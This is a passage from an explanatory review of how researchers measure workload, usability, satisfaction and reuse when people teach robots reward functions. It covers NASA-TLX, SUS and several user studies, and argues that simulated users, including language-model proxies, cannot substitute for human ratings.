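| Satisfaction with the learned behaviour | How much the person likes what the robot does after training | Ratings or choices after watching the trained robot |
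| Satisfaction with the teaching process | How much the person liked giving answers or demonstrations | Ratings or rankings of teaching methods |
| Effort spent | The time, answers and corrections that the teaching took | Computer logs |
| Effort felt (workload) | The effort the person reports afterwards | The NASA-TLX questionnaire |
| Willingness to reuse | The person's stated intention to use the system again | A question at the end of the session |
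| Actual reuse | Whether the person uses the system again when free not to | Logs over weeks, or a free choice at a later session |

### Where the measures come apart

A person can enjoy teaching a system but dislike how it then behaves. For example, a passenger might enjoy choosing between short clips of a car, then discover that the trained car tailgates. If the researcher hands out the questionnaire before the passenger has watched the trained car, it can only measure the passenger's opinion of the teaching. Something like the opposite happened in the robot-arm experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, where participants preferred the behaviour of a robot that had been tedious to train.

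Teaching a robot can be enjoyable without being easy. A keen cook might enjoy showing a robot how to fold dough because it is demanding, whereas answering 40 simple questions about vacuuming routes could be effortless and dull. The vacuuming task would score better on workload even though it was less enjoyable.

The same ten minutes can be restful for one person and exhausting for another, so the effort people spend can differ from the effort they feel. Waiting 45 seconds for the next query takes time but no thought. Low measured effort can also be a sign of failure. In *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026), 12 people told a computer how things should move in a 3D scene, such as how a castle door should open. They used speech alone, speech with pointing, or speech with pointing and hand demonstrations. Some gave up early, which reduced their recorded time and word count.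 The researchers therefore interpreted both figures alongside the share of tasks that participants declared finished, which was 47% with speech alone and 89% with all three inputs.

Users' satisfaction with a system does not determine whether they will use it again. A passenger whose car has learned their preferences perfectly has no reason to teach it again, so researchers who ask about reuse should specify whether they mean the trained car or the teaching method. A warehouse worker may dislike a robot but use it every day because the employer provides no other.

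Finally, stated reuse can differ from actual reuse. A participant may sincerely say in the laboratory that they would use the system again, then never open its settings at home because something else is always more urgent.

### Measuring workload

Researchers usually measure perceived effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024. After a task, people rate six aspects of their experience. The middle column below paraphrases the questions in *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robotic help with medication in dementia care.

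| Scale | What the person rates | What might raise it when teaching a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding the task was | Two trajectories that differ in five ways at once |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding it was | Pushing a heavy arm through a demonstration |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | A clip that plays only once |
| Performance | How successful the person felt | No sign that the robot is improving |
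| Effort | How hard they had to work for that level of success | Replaying every clip several times |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt | Long waits between queries |

NASA combines the six ratings into a weighted average. The person compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it.

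Most researchers now skip this step and take the plain average, called raw TLX, because the weighting takes time and has no clear benefit. The two scores often correlate highly, but *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) warns that they can differ widely. Suppose someone rates the scales, in the order of the table, as 60, 10, 20, 20, 50 and 20 out of 100. The raw score is 30. If mental demand and effort mattered most to this person, giving weights of 5, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 3, the weighted score is about 41.

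The performance scale is easy to score backwards, because success should lower the workload score. El Alaoui and colleagues used a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (failed). A researcher who instead asks "How successful were you?" on a scale from low to high has to reverse the answers before averaging, or success will raise the workload score.

An average can also hide a change in one scale. In the study by El Alaoui and colleagues, the overall raw scores for speech, speech with pointing, and all inputs were 45.5, 48.8 and 40.8, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.123). The main drawback of the new method was physical demand, which rose from 2.9 with speech alone to 18.8 and 23.3 when people used their hands. This difference remained significant after correction for testing six scales (p = 0.009).

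The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, rates the questionnaire at 38% on a checklist of good practice in building questionnaires. But *Synthetic TLX* cites several decades of independent evaluations that support the questionnaire's reliability and sensitivity. The questionnaire is a reasonable choice for comparing two teaching methods within one study if the researchers report the six scales as well as the average.

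### Usability scores, ratings and choices

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, covers how easy a system is to use and to learn. People rate ten statements, five favourable and five unfavourable, from 1 to 5. The researcher subtracts 1 from each answer to a favourable statement and subtracts each answer to an unfavourable one from 5, then adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5. Somebody who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one scores 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75.

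SUS scores range from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. The average across many different products is usually reported as about 68. One of the ten statements is about wanting to use the system frequently, so the score mixes ease of use with willingness to reuse. It also doesn't separate users' experience of teaching the system from their opinion of what it learned, so the designers of a reward-learning system that scores 75 can't tell whether to improve the questions it asks or the robot's behavior.

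For narrower topics, researchers write their own Likert items, which are statements that people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A single item is quick, but its score depends on one wording and one moment's judgement. Averaging several items on the same topic cancels some of this noise. Cronbach's α measures how well the items agree. For two items with equal variance and correlation r, it is

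α = 2r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.6, for example, α is 0.75. Pairing a favourable statement with an unfavourable one also guards against people who agree with everything. On a seven-point scale, the researcher replaces an answer x to the unfavourable statement with 8 − x, so a person who answers 6 to both gets (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, the midpoint.

People find it easier to compare things than to rate them one at a time, so many studies end with a forced choice ("Which would you keep?") or a ranking. These show which method a participant prefers, but not how strongly, or whether the participant thought any of the methods was good.

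The results can also depend on the question. In the study by El Alaoui and colleagues, nine of the 12 participants said they would keep the version with all inputs, two chose speech with pointing and one chose speech alone (p = 0.012). But when they ranked the versions by willingness to use them again, only six put the full version first and five put speech with pointing first, and the differences in rank were not significant. At least three people wanted to keep a version that they had not ranked first for reuse. They may have chosen to keep the most capable version but ranked the most comfortable one first.

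### From stated intention to actual use

Research on technology acceptance examines why people adopt new tools. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Fred Davis (1989) asked office workers about software they already used. Their ratings of its usefulness correlated at 0.63 with their reported use, and their ratings of its ease of use correlated at 0.45. In a second study, students briefly tried two graphics programs and predicted their future use. The correlations with predicted use were 0.85 for usefulness and 0.59 for ease of use.

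Usefulness ranked first in both studies, which suggests that people will put up with some tedium for a robot that does what they want. The higher correlations in the second study are weaker evidence than they look, because the students had not yet used the programs in their own work. They were answering two related questions on the same questionnaire, and people tend to answer such questions consistently.

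Experiments that follow people afterwards show a weaker link between intentions and behaviour. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. Many of these experiments concerned health habits, so the results may not carry over to robots. If they did, an increase in stated willingness to reuse a robot would lead to an increase in actual use roughly half as large.

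The gap between intended and actual reuse may be larger after a laboratory study because participants have already set the time aside, a researcher has installed everything, and participants may give encouraging answers out of politeness. El Alaoui and colleagues paid their participants with a $20 gift card and asked about reuse minutes after the last task. The answers are useful for comparing versions of a system, since politeness should affect all of them about equally, but they are a poor forecast of how many people would use any version a month later. Researchers can find that out only by leaving the system with people and counting how many use it.

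### Recovery, workload and preference in one experiment

Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu measured several of these together in *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026. They start from the problem that people often neglect some features of a task when demonstrating it. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may watch the laptop on the table and forget the person sitting next to it, so the robot learns a misleading weight for distance from people. An earlier method can detect which features a set of demonstrations neglected, and the researchers use its results in two ways.

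The first is an informed prior, a better set of starting probabilities for the weights. The system keeps what it has learned about features that the demonstrations covered well. It treats all weights as equally plausible for neglected features, and assumes a weight near zero for irrelevant ones, such as distance from an apple. Because the system uses active learning, it now asks mainly about the neglected features.

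The second is an explanation. Before the queries, the person reads that the robot is uncertain about, say, distance to the laptop, and that they should focus on this when comparing. The learner then changes how it interprets the answers. Its choice model has a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

P(A) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × φᵢ(A))

Here φᵢ(A) is the total of feature i over trajectory A. After an explanation, the learner sets βᵢ to zero for every feature except the named one, on the assumption that the person ignored the others.

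The user study had a 2×2 within-subjects design, in which each of 12 participants tried all four combinations of prior (ordinary or informed) and explanation (with or without). The researchers told them that the robot should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. In each condition, participants answered ten queries for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the person, so each participant answered 80 queries in total. A simulated demonstrator had produced the demonstrations, so everyone began from the same point.

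Recovery is the average true reward of the test trajectories that the learned reward rated highest, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set. The table gives each gain over the first condition as d_z, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of participants' gains. Workload is the raw TLX score out of 100.

| Condition | Gain in recovery (d_z) | Workload | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
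|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior, no explanation | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior, no explanation | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary prior, explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior, explanation | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The informed prior strongly improved recovery (partial η² = 0.92). Partial η² is the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors and stable differences between people. In this design it equals F / (F + 11), and F was 126.68. A value this high means the gain was very consistent across participants, but not necessarily large in practical terms. Explanations also improved recovery (partial η² = 0.87), and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

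The prior had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.985), which makes sense because participants saw the same screen and answered the same number of queries. Explanations lowered workload by about 7.5 points (p = 0.002). They also made the queries easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026), according to two-item scales.

A third scale, meant to measure how well participants could express what the robot needed to learn, showed no significant effect (p = 0.113). Its two statements were about whether the queries covered important parts of the task or wasted time on unimportant ones. A participant could agree that the queries were well chosen and still feel unable to express what the robot needed to learn, so the scale may not have measured what it was meant to.

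In the two middle rows of the table, the informed prior alone and the explanation alone gave nearly the same recovery (p = 0.976), but the mean workload was 25.1 with the prior and 17.6 with the explanation. A researcher who measured only recovery would have had no reason to choose between them.

#### What the ranking adds

Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). The researchers used a Friedman test, which measures how far the mean ranks lie from the value they would have if nobody had a preference, here 2.5:

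χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (mean rank − 2.5)²

With N = 12 participants and k = 4 conditions, this gives 4.3, below the significance threshold of 7.8. The same mean ranks from 22 people would have exceeded that threshold. The test was also for any difference among the four conditions, whereas the hypothesis was only that people prefer having an explanation. A rough calculation from the published ranks gives about p = 0.05 for a direct test of that hypothesis. The ranking therefore doesn't establish or rule out a preference for explanations.

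The comments suggest that participants disagreed about the help. One said that knowing where the robot was uncertain made teaching easier. Another preferred to balance the features on their own, and a third was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest. Average workload can fall even when a minority would rather do without the help.

The informed prior without an explanation had the worst mean rank, although it led to better recovery than the ordinary prior. Participants could hardly have taken the better recovery into account, because the procedure never showed them the trained robot. They were ranking ways of being asked questions, so their satisfaction with the learned behaviour remains unknown.

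### Explanations in simulation and with people

Merker and colleagues had also tested both ideas on simulated users. After ten queries, the informed prior did 11.3% better than the standard method over 20 simulated settings, and it also helped the human participants.

The simulations and the user study gave different results for explanations. When simulated users received explanations under the ordinary prior, recovery levelled off lower than it did without them in both test scenes, whether the demonstrations had neglected one feature or two. With people, the same combination clearly beat the ordinary prior alone after ten queries (p = 0.001). Under the informed prior with one neglected feature, as in the user study, simulated recovery with explanations peaked early and then declined, but human participants did best with the informed prior and explanations together.

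The results may diverge partly because the tests ended at different points. The plateau comes later in a run, and participants stopped after ten queries, when explanations may still have been helping more than hurting. This fits the researchers' account of the plateau, in which answers that concern only the neglected feature quickly reveal its weight but not how to balance it against the others. The learner limits the overall length of the weight vector, so the other weights shrink as this one grows.

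The simulated user also ignores every feature except the named one, whereas people who read "please focus on this feature" probably still notice a mug tipping over, so their answers would retain some information about the balance. Participants also found the queries easier with explanations, which may have reduced their errors, and the simulation did not include this effect. The study did not test these possibilities separately. But a designer who saw only the simulated results for the ordinary prior could easily have dropped explanations, the one change that made teaching less work for people.

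### The same explanations with demonstrations

The workload benefit depends on what people have to do. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier study, 12 participants taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand. The robot asked for new demonstrations in one of three ways: without guidance, after acting out what it had learned so far, or with an explanation that named the neglected feature.

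Explanations again led to better recovery. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 with explanations and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Some of this difference came from the learner, which gave extra weight to the named feature only when there was an explanation. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

Explanations improved recovery without detectably changing workload, which was 25.6 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after the robot's own attempt (p = 0.480). Participants pushed the same arm through the same motion for the same number of demonstrations in each condition, and knowing what to concentrate on did not reduce the physical effort. There was no clear preference for explanations either. Five people preferred them, five preferred to see the robot's attempt first and two preferred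 no guidance. Several of those who preferred to see the attempt liked having a concrete path to correct.

Merker and colleagues later compared the workload of these demonstrations with that of the comparison queries in the October study. Physical demand was clearly higher for demonstrations (31.7) than for comparisons (3.8), but the difference in overall workload (24.2 versus 17.4) was not significant (p = 0.205). The two groups were made up of different people, and one used a real arm while the other used a screen, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one study.

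### Better usability without a clear fall in workload

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE*, tested a system that learns how a person wants a virtual room arranged. The user edits a living room in virtual reality by speaking and pointing. The system extracts preferences from the edits, such as seats facing each other, and applies them to the next room. The researchers randomly assigned 42 participants to a version that remembered preferences between rooms or one that did not. Each participant worked on three rooms of different shapes.

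People using the adaptive version made fewer edits per room, averaging 5.62 compared with 8.52 (p < 0.001). They also gave it a higher SUS score, 78.3 compared with 73.2 (p = 0.034). This improvement is modest, about the same as moving two of the ten answers by one step each. Mean workload did not differ significantly (2.89 with the adaptive version and 3.10 without it, p = 0.185), although physical demand and effort were significantly lower with the adaptive version.

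Reducing edits by a third thus improved usability slightly but did not clearly change overall workload. The number of edits was also an inconsistent measure of satisfaction. Participants who were happier with the style of the furniture made fewer style edits (r = −0.42 in the second room and −0.64 in the third), but satisfaction with the spacing of objects was not significantly related to the number of spacing edits. The researchers suspect that imprecise controllers led people to keep nudging furniture whether or not they liked the layout.

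Each participant worked towards one of three assigned profiles, such as a sociable room with armchairs in a circle. This made it possible to judge whether the system had learned the right thing, but it also meant that the satisfaction ratings measured how well a room matched the participant's instructions, not whether the participant would have wanted to live in it.

### A satisfaction score without a comparison

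In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people personalised the vibration of a game controller. They felt two vibrations at a time, chose the better one and rated how sure they were. After 40 comparisons, which took just under 13 minutes on average, the system recommended a vibration. Satisfaction with it averaged 6.54 out of 7 on a single item, and workload was 3.71 out of 20.

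Those are good scores, but every participant used the same system, so there is no baseline to compare them with. Most people may simply enjoy a vibrating controller, or may hesitate to criticise a recommendation that they spent 13 minutes helping to produce. If a random vibration had scored 6.4, the 40 comparisons would have achieved very little, but if it had scored 3, they would have been well worth the time. Zhang and colleagues argue for comparisons over ratings because people lack a stable internal scale and may give the same vibration a 5 early in a session and a 3 later. The satisfaction item is itself a rating, so their argument applies to it too.

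After the training, participants tuned three favourite vibrations by hand, and the researchers checked where each person's best one ranked in the learned model. On average, it ranked above 81% of all possible vibrations, so the model placed almost a fifth of them above the person's own best. A blind choice between the system's recommendation and a hand-tuned vibration would have shown how close the system had come, but the researchers did not include one.

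The model did much better on held-out choices, predicting 92.3% of them correctly. However, each participant made only four such choices, which included an easy one between the vibrations that the model rated best and worst. The learned preferences could separate very different vibrations but were too coarse to identify a favourite, and the satisfaction score of 6.54 does not reflect this limitation. Accuracy and the various measures of experience cannot substitute for one another, so a study has to measure each one it intends to draw conclusions about.

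## Why a simulated user cannot report satisfaction

A programmer can make a simulated user print a satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7 at the end of a session, but the 6 would come from the programmer. The case against using simulation to measure satisfaction, felt effort or willingness to reuse a system generalises this point. It has three premises:

1. A simulated user's output depends only on what its designer supplied: a reward, a choice model and perhaps a cost for each question.
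2. People's satisfaction, felt effort and willingness to reuse a system also depend on fatigue, understanding, trust, expectations and the available alternatives.
3. Deriving these experiences from a simulated session requires a rule that links records of interaction to what people report, and only data from people can validate that rule.

If all three hold, a simulation alone is no evidence about how people would experience a system.

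Most reward-learning studies use simulated users that fit the first premise. Repeating a run with the same weights, β, queries and random seed produces the same answers, because nothing else can influence them.

Many more things influence a passenger who is teaching a car. They may be tired by the thirtieth question, or may never have understood whether to judge comfort or safety. They may stop trusting the system after it shows them a near-collision. If teaching the car takes ten minutes, someone who expected two will be less happy than someone who expected twenty. Whether people would use the system again also depends on the alternatives, since few will answer 20 questions if the car has a "comfort" button that works nearly as well.

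The third premise matters because different rules can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose method A asks 20 questions and takes 5 seconds to compute each one, while method B asks 12 and takes 45 seconds. If a person needs 10 seconds per answer, A takes 5 minutes and B takes 11. B is easier if effort means the number of answers, but A is easier if it means total time. The simulation gives both numbers but no reason to prefer either rule. Most people would guess, perhaps correctly, that the extra six minutes matter more, but they would base that guess on their experience of people rather than on the simulation.

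### Two systems with the same record

In a thought experiment, two systems ask an oracle user the same 20 questions in the same order and learn from the answers in the same way. The first shows each pair of clips immediately, above two clearly labelled buttons. The second makes the user wait 45 seconds for each pair and labels the buttons with meaningless file names.

The oracle does not watch clips, read labels or wait, so both systems get the same answers and learn the same weights. Any score a researcher calculates from the two records will therefore be the same for both systems. If people would rate the first system 6 and the second 3, that score must be wrong by at least 1.5 points for one of them.

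The researcher could add waiting times to the record, which would show that the second system wasted 15 minutes. But the simulation cannot determine by how many points those 15 minutes would lower a user's rating. The confusing labels would still not appear in the record, because the oracle never presses the wrong button. The researcher could program it to do so 10% of the time, but would have to watch people to find out whether 10% was realistic.

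The robot-arm study described earlier came fairly close to this situation. Bıyık and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparison queries so that a simulated agent would get about equally close to the true reward with either system. Yet participants significantly preferred the system that used comparisons for training a robot in future (p < 0.05).

This result doesn't match the thought experiment exactly, because the robot trained only on demonstrations often did the task badly. Part of the users' preference therefore reflects a difference in learning that did not appear in the simulation. The complaints about waiting match the thought experiment more closely, because a simulated agent learns just as well from a query that took 45 seconds to compute.

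### Effort that a formula can compute

One objection is that a simulation could measure at least part of people's effort, because some questions are hard to answer for reasons a computer can calculate. *Asking Easy Questions* is a useful test of this idea because Bıyık and colleagues first calculated which questions should be easy and then asked people.

The method they wanted to improve, volume removal, chooses the query that should eliminate the most candidate weights. With two options, this means maximising

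score = 1 − (p_A² + p_B²)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over all the candidates. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both answers are equally likely. This can happen because half the candidate passengers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, in which case the answer is very informative. It can also happen because every candidate is indifferent. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query under volume removal. They explain that the method works in practice only because the search usually settles on some other query.

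Their alternative maximises information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over the candidates. It represents how unsure the person would be. The table shows four queries for which half the candidates favour A and half favour B, equally strongly.

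| Chance of picking the favoured option | Volume removal score | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (identical options) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Volume removal scores all four queries equally, whereas information gain favours those that a person could answer confidently. Information gain needs no separate term for how easy a query is to answer, because the robot learns less from an unreliable answer.

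#### What the simulation predicted

The researchers simulated users with 100 random reward functions in four settings: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. In all four, the system learned faster when it chose questions by information gain than when it used volume removal. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially to the early questions.

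In some runs, the simulated users could also answer "about equal". The choice model for this option has a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that the user can perceive. With the researchers' setting of δ = 1, a user who sees two identical clips answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. Adding the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further.

Because this was a matched simulation, wrong answers were almost certain to decrease, and the decrease did not show that people would find the questions easier.

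#### What people confirmed

Fifteen people then answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 did so with a real robot arm. In each setting, each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

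Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. Volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that looked the same to participants in the driving and tossing tasks, but not with the real arm.

The formula therefore correctly predicted which method people would find easier, but it could have been wrong, because it counts a question as easy if one option has a much higher reward, regardless of how hard it is to see why. For example, a passenger might have to choose between a fast clip with three lane changes and a slow one that passes close to a cyclist. Even if their weights clearly favour one clip, they might need to watch both several times to work that out. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the accuracy of their model of the human.

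The ratings also cover only the ease of individual questions. Because the study mixed the two methods' questions, no participant experienced a whole session with either method, so none could have judged which was more tiring over 15 questions or which they would rather use again.

#### Putting a cost on questions

Even easy questions take time, so Bıyık and colleagues extended the method with a cost c(Q) for each query Q. The robot asks the query with the highest value of

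information gain − c(Q)

and stops when even the best query has a negative value. The researchers suggest that the cost could reflect the time needed to answer, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how easy the question is to interpret.

They argue that the robot can stop once no single question is worth its cost, because answers reveal overlapping information and so a longer series would not be worth its total cost either. The proof assumes that the cost of a question stays the same. If practice makes later questions easier, the robot could stop too soon. The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the best question one at a time is provably close to choosing the best possible series, but in the later journal version, Bıyık and colleagues state that information gain offers no such guarantee.

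The cost they tested favours questions in which the two trajectories differ mainly in one feature:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

With ε = 1, a question comparing two clips that differ by 0.8 in speed and 0.1 in distance has a cost of 0.3. If the clips differ by 0.8 and 0.7, the cost is 0.9. If both questions have an information gain of 0.5, the gain minus the cost is 0.2 for the first and −0.4 for the second. The robot would ask the first question, and would stop if only the second were available.

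The researchers set ε using 100 simulated users, so that the robot would stop at about the point where alignment levelled off. In tests with 100 other simulated users, it stopped at nearly the best moment in every setting, but "best" meant the highest total of information minus a cost that the researchers had defined themselves.

Information gain is measured in bits, so the penalty for asking a question must be too, and no simulation can establish how many bits a minute of a passenger's time is worth. The value of ε depended on when learning slowed down rather than when people had had enough. In the user study, everyone answered a fixed number of questions from each method, so nobody tested whether the robot would stop when people wanted it to.

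### Models fitted to people's ratings

A researcher could learn a formula for effort from data instead of writing one. The researcher would have many people teach several systems and rate the experience, then fit a statistical model to predict the ratings from session logs. A simulated user could then produce logs for a new system, and the model would predict ratings from them. This approach is sound, but the third premise still holds, because the fitted model is the linking rule and people's ratings validate it.

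Such a model becomes less trustworthy as the new system differs more from the old ones. Suppose users rate sessions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rating is 6 for 5-minute sessions and 5 for 15-minute sessions. A straight line through these points predicts a reasonable 5.5 for a 10-minute session, but 0.5 for an hour-long one, which is below the bottom of the scale. Real ratings might fall slowly up to 20 minutes and then drop sharply, but data from shorter sessions cannot show this.

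A new kind of question is a bigger problem than a longer session. The pilot by Basu and colleagues suggested that asking people which feature mattered can change how reliably they compare trajectories. A model fitted only to plain comparisons would have no data on this effect. Similarly, a model would have no data on the effect of the confusing buttons in the thought experiment if all the systems in its data had clear ones.

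To check for this, researchers should leave out the data from one system, fit the model to the others and predict the ratings of the one left out. Leaving out random people instead overstates how well the model predicts ratings of a new system, because the model has already been fitted to other people's ratings of the same system. If 100 people each rate one of five systems, the data contain 100 ratings but only five examples of how a system's design affects ratings.

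The simulated user's logs can also cause errors. People replay clips, hesitate and lose their place, so their sessions take longer than those of a simulated user that doesn't. Even a model that has correctly learned how people feel about long sessions will therefore overestimate satisfaction when it is given the simulated logs.

Within these limits, a fitted model can be useful. A company with ratings from thousands of teaching sessions in its car could reasonably use one to predict how customers would react to 15 questions instead of 12 on the same screen. It would need new ratings to predict much about how they would react to a system that asks questions aloud while they drive.

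### Language models in the user's place

Language models weaken the first premise. A language model that plays a passenger has learned from human writing, including complaints about slow software, so its answers depend on more than a reward and a choice model. Given a description of the two interfaces in the thought experiment, it would probably rate the slow, confusing one lower. The important question is whether such models respond as people do, which three studies from 2026 tested for task success, satisfaction and reliance. None of the studies involved teaching a reward to a robot.

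#### Task success

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps a customer with requests such as returning an item. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in the correct state and gives the customer all the necessary information. A language model normally plays the customer.

The researchers first kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across these models.

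They then selected 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five trial runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed successfully. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four tasks. Most groups had about 40 people.

With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on average across the six levels, close to the 50% with simulated customers. But errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. At the hardest level, the success rate was 0% in simulation and 30.8% with people. At another level, it was 60% in simulation and 39.0% with people. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks that people completed at each level, was 15.1 points.

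The way the researchers chose the tasks explains some of this gap. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the 0% group probably includes some tasks that would succeed in further simulated runs. But their selection of tasks cannot explain the differences between groups of people, because the simulated figures were the same for every group.

The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates with the two groups were 50.6% and 39.4%. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant.

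Simulated customers also used polite expressions such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 49% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with about 25% of the failures with people, which were more often due to misunderstandings by the customer. A developer who relied on the simulation could spend time correcting the agent's actions when its explanations needed more work.

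Seshadri and colleagues measured task success, which a computer can check from the database and the conversation. Their results do not directly show how well language models simulate satisfaction, which is harder to measure, but they give little reason to assume that the simulation is accurate without testing it.

#### Satisfaction with personalised reports

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, did test satisfaction. Their system, MyScholarQA, answers research questions by writing reports based on scientific papers. It first infers a profile of the user from papers they have chosen. It then suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a particular topic, and carries out the ones the user accepts.

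The researchers began with simulated users, represented by sets of published papers, and had a language model judge the results. MyScholarQA beat all the other systems on three of five measures of report quality. This kind of test is the norm. Among 31 papers on personalisation at a major language-technology conference in 2025, Balepur and colleagues found only two that included studies with real end users.

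They then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each while the participants used the system with their own papers and questions. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and tailored parts of reports. From all 1,044 judgements, the interviewers identified nine common reasons for dissatisfaction. For example, the system overstated what a person knew, suggested changes that were too narrow, or wrote reports that were too vague. The earlier measures had detected none of these problems.

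Some of the reasons fit the second premise well. Participants rejected certain suggestions because they did not trust the system to carry them out. One participant avoided complex suggestions until they felt that the system "understood the basics". A judge given only the text could not predict these rejections, because the suggestions could still be good.

The researchers tested whether language models could have predicted people's satisfaction. They matched each output a person disliked with two the same person liked, one of which was as similar in style as possible to the disliked output. Four language models received the same background information as the person, a definition of the possible problem and six examples. None predicted satisfaction significantly better than always answering "satisfied", which would be right about two-thirds of the time.

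The models' judgements may still have contained some information despite this result. Suppose people like two-thirds of the outputs, and a judge flags 60% of the disliked ones and 35% of the liked ones. The judge would be right 63% of the time, less often than if it always answered "satisfied", but its warnings would still help a developer decide which outputs to show people first. The study does show that these judges were not accurate enough to replace people's ratings.

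Balepur and colleagues found that changing the number of examples made little difference. They note that a different prompt or a reward model trained on more data might work better. Such a reward model would be fitted to people's ratings and would have the limits described above.

#### Reliance on an AI's answer

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested a decision closer to willingness to reuse. In an earlier study, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on the full answer or look the information up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI system expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. The published results give the proportion who relied on the answer for each of the 15 combinations of subject and certainty.

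Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to language models. The smallest model always chose to look up the answer, while another almost always relied on the AI system unless it sounded unsure. In a second test, they calculated how likely each model was to choose each option and averaged over both orders of the options, because swapping them changed the rates by 4 to 8 points on average.

The table compares the closest model in the second test, Mistral Small, with people for the mathematics questions.

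| Certainty expressed | People who relied on the answer | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1% | 43.2% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Weak | 14.6% | 13.5% |

The model correctly relied more on confident answers, but the effect was much too small. Across all 15 combinations, its rates were off by an average of 22.5 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the study with new people would differ from the first by only 2.5 points.

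The model's average error in predicting differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, was 8.3 points, compared with an expected 3.5 for new people. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would have given an error of 4.6. A designer who used the model to find where people rely too much on AI would therefore have done better to ignore its predictions about subjects.

A simple rule fitted to the human results did far better on the rates. It predicted the average for each level of certainty, whatever the subject, and had an error of 3.2 points. This comparison favors the rule, because Wang and Hu tested it on the same results they used to calculate its three averages. They had no second set of human results to test it on.

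Giving the models descriptions of different users did not solve the problem. For one model, it reduced the average error in the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

The evidence comes only from one study of 50 people, whose individual answers were unavailable, and from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Stronger models may do better, but finding out requires comparing them with people again. A more capable model will not necessarily match people more closely, because it may understand instructions that some customers misread.

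### A limited use at an early stage

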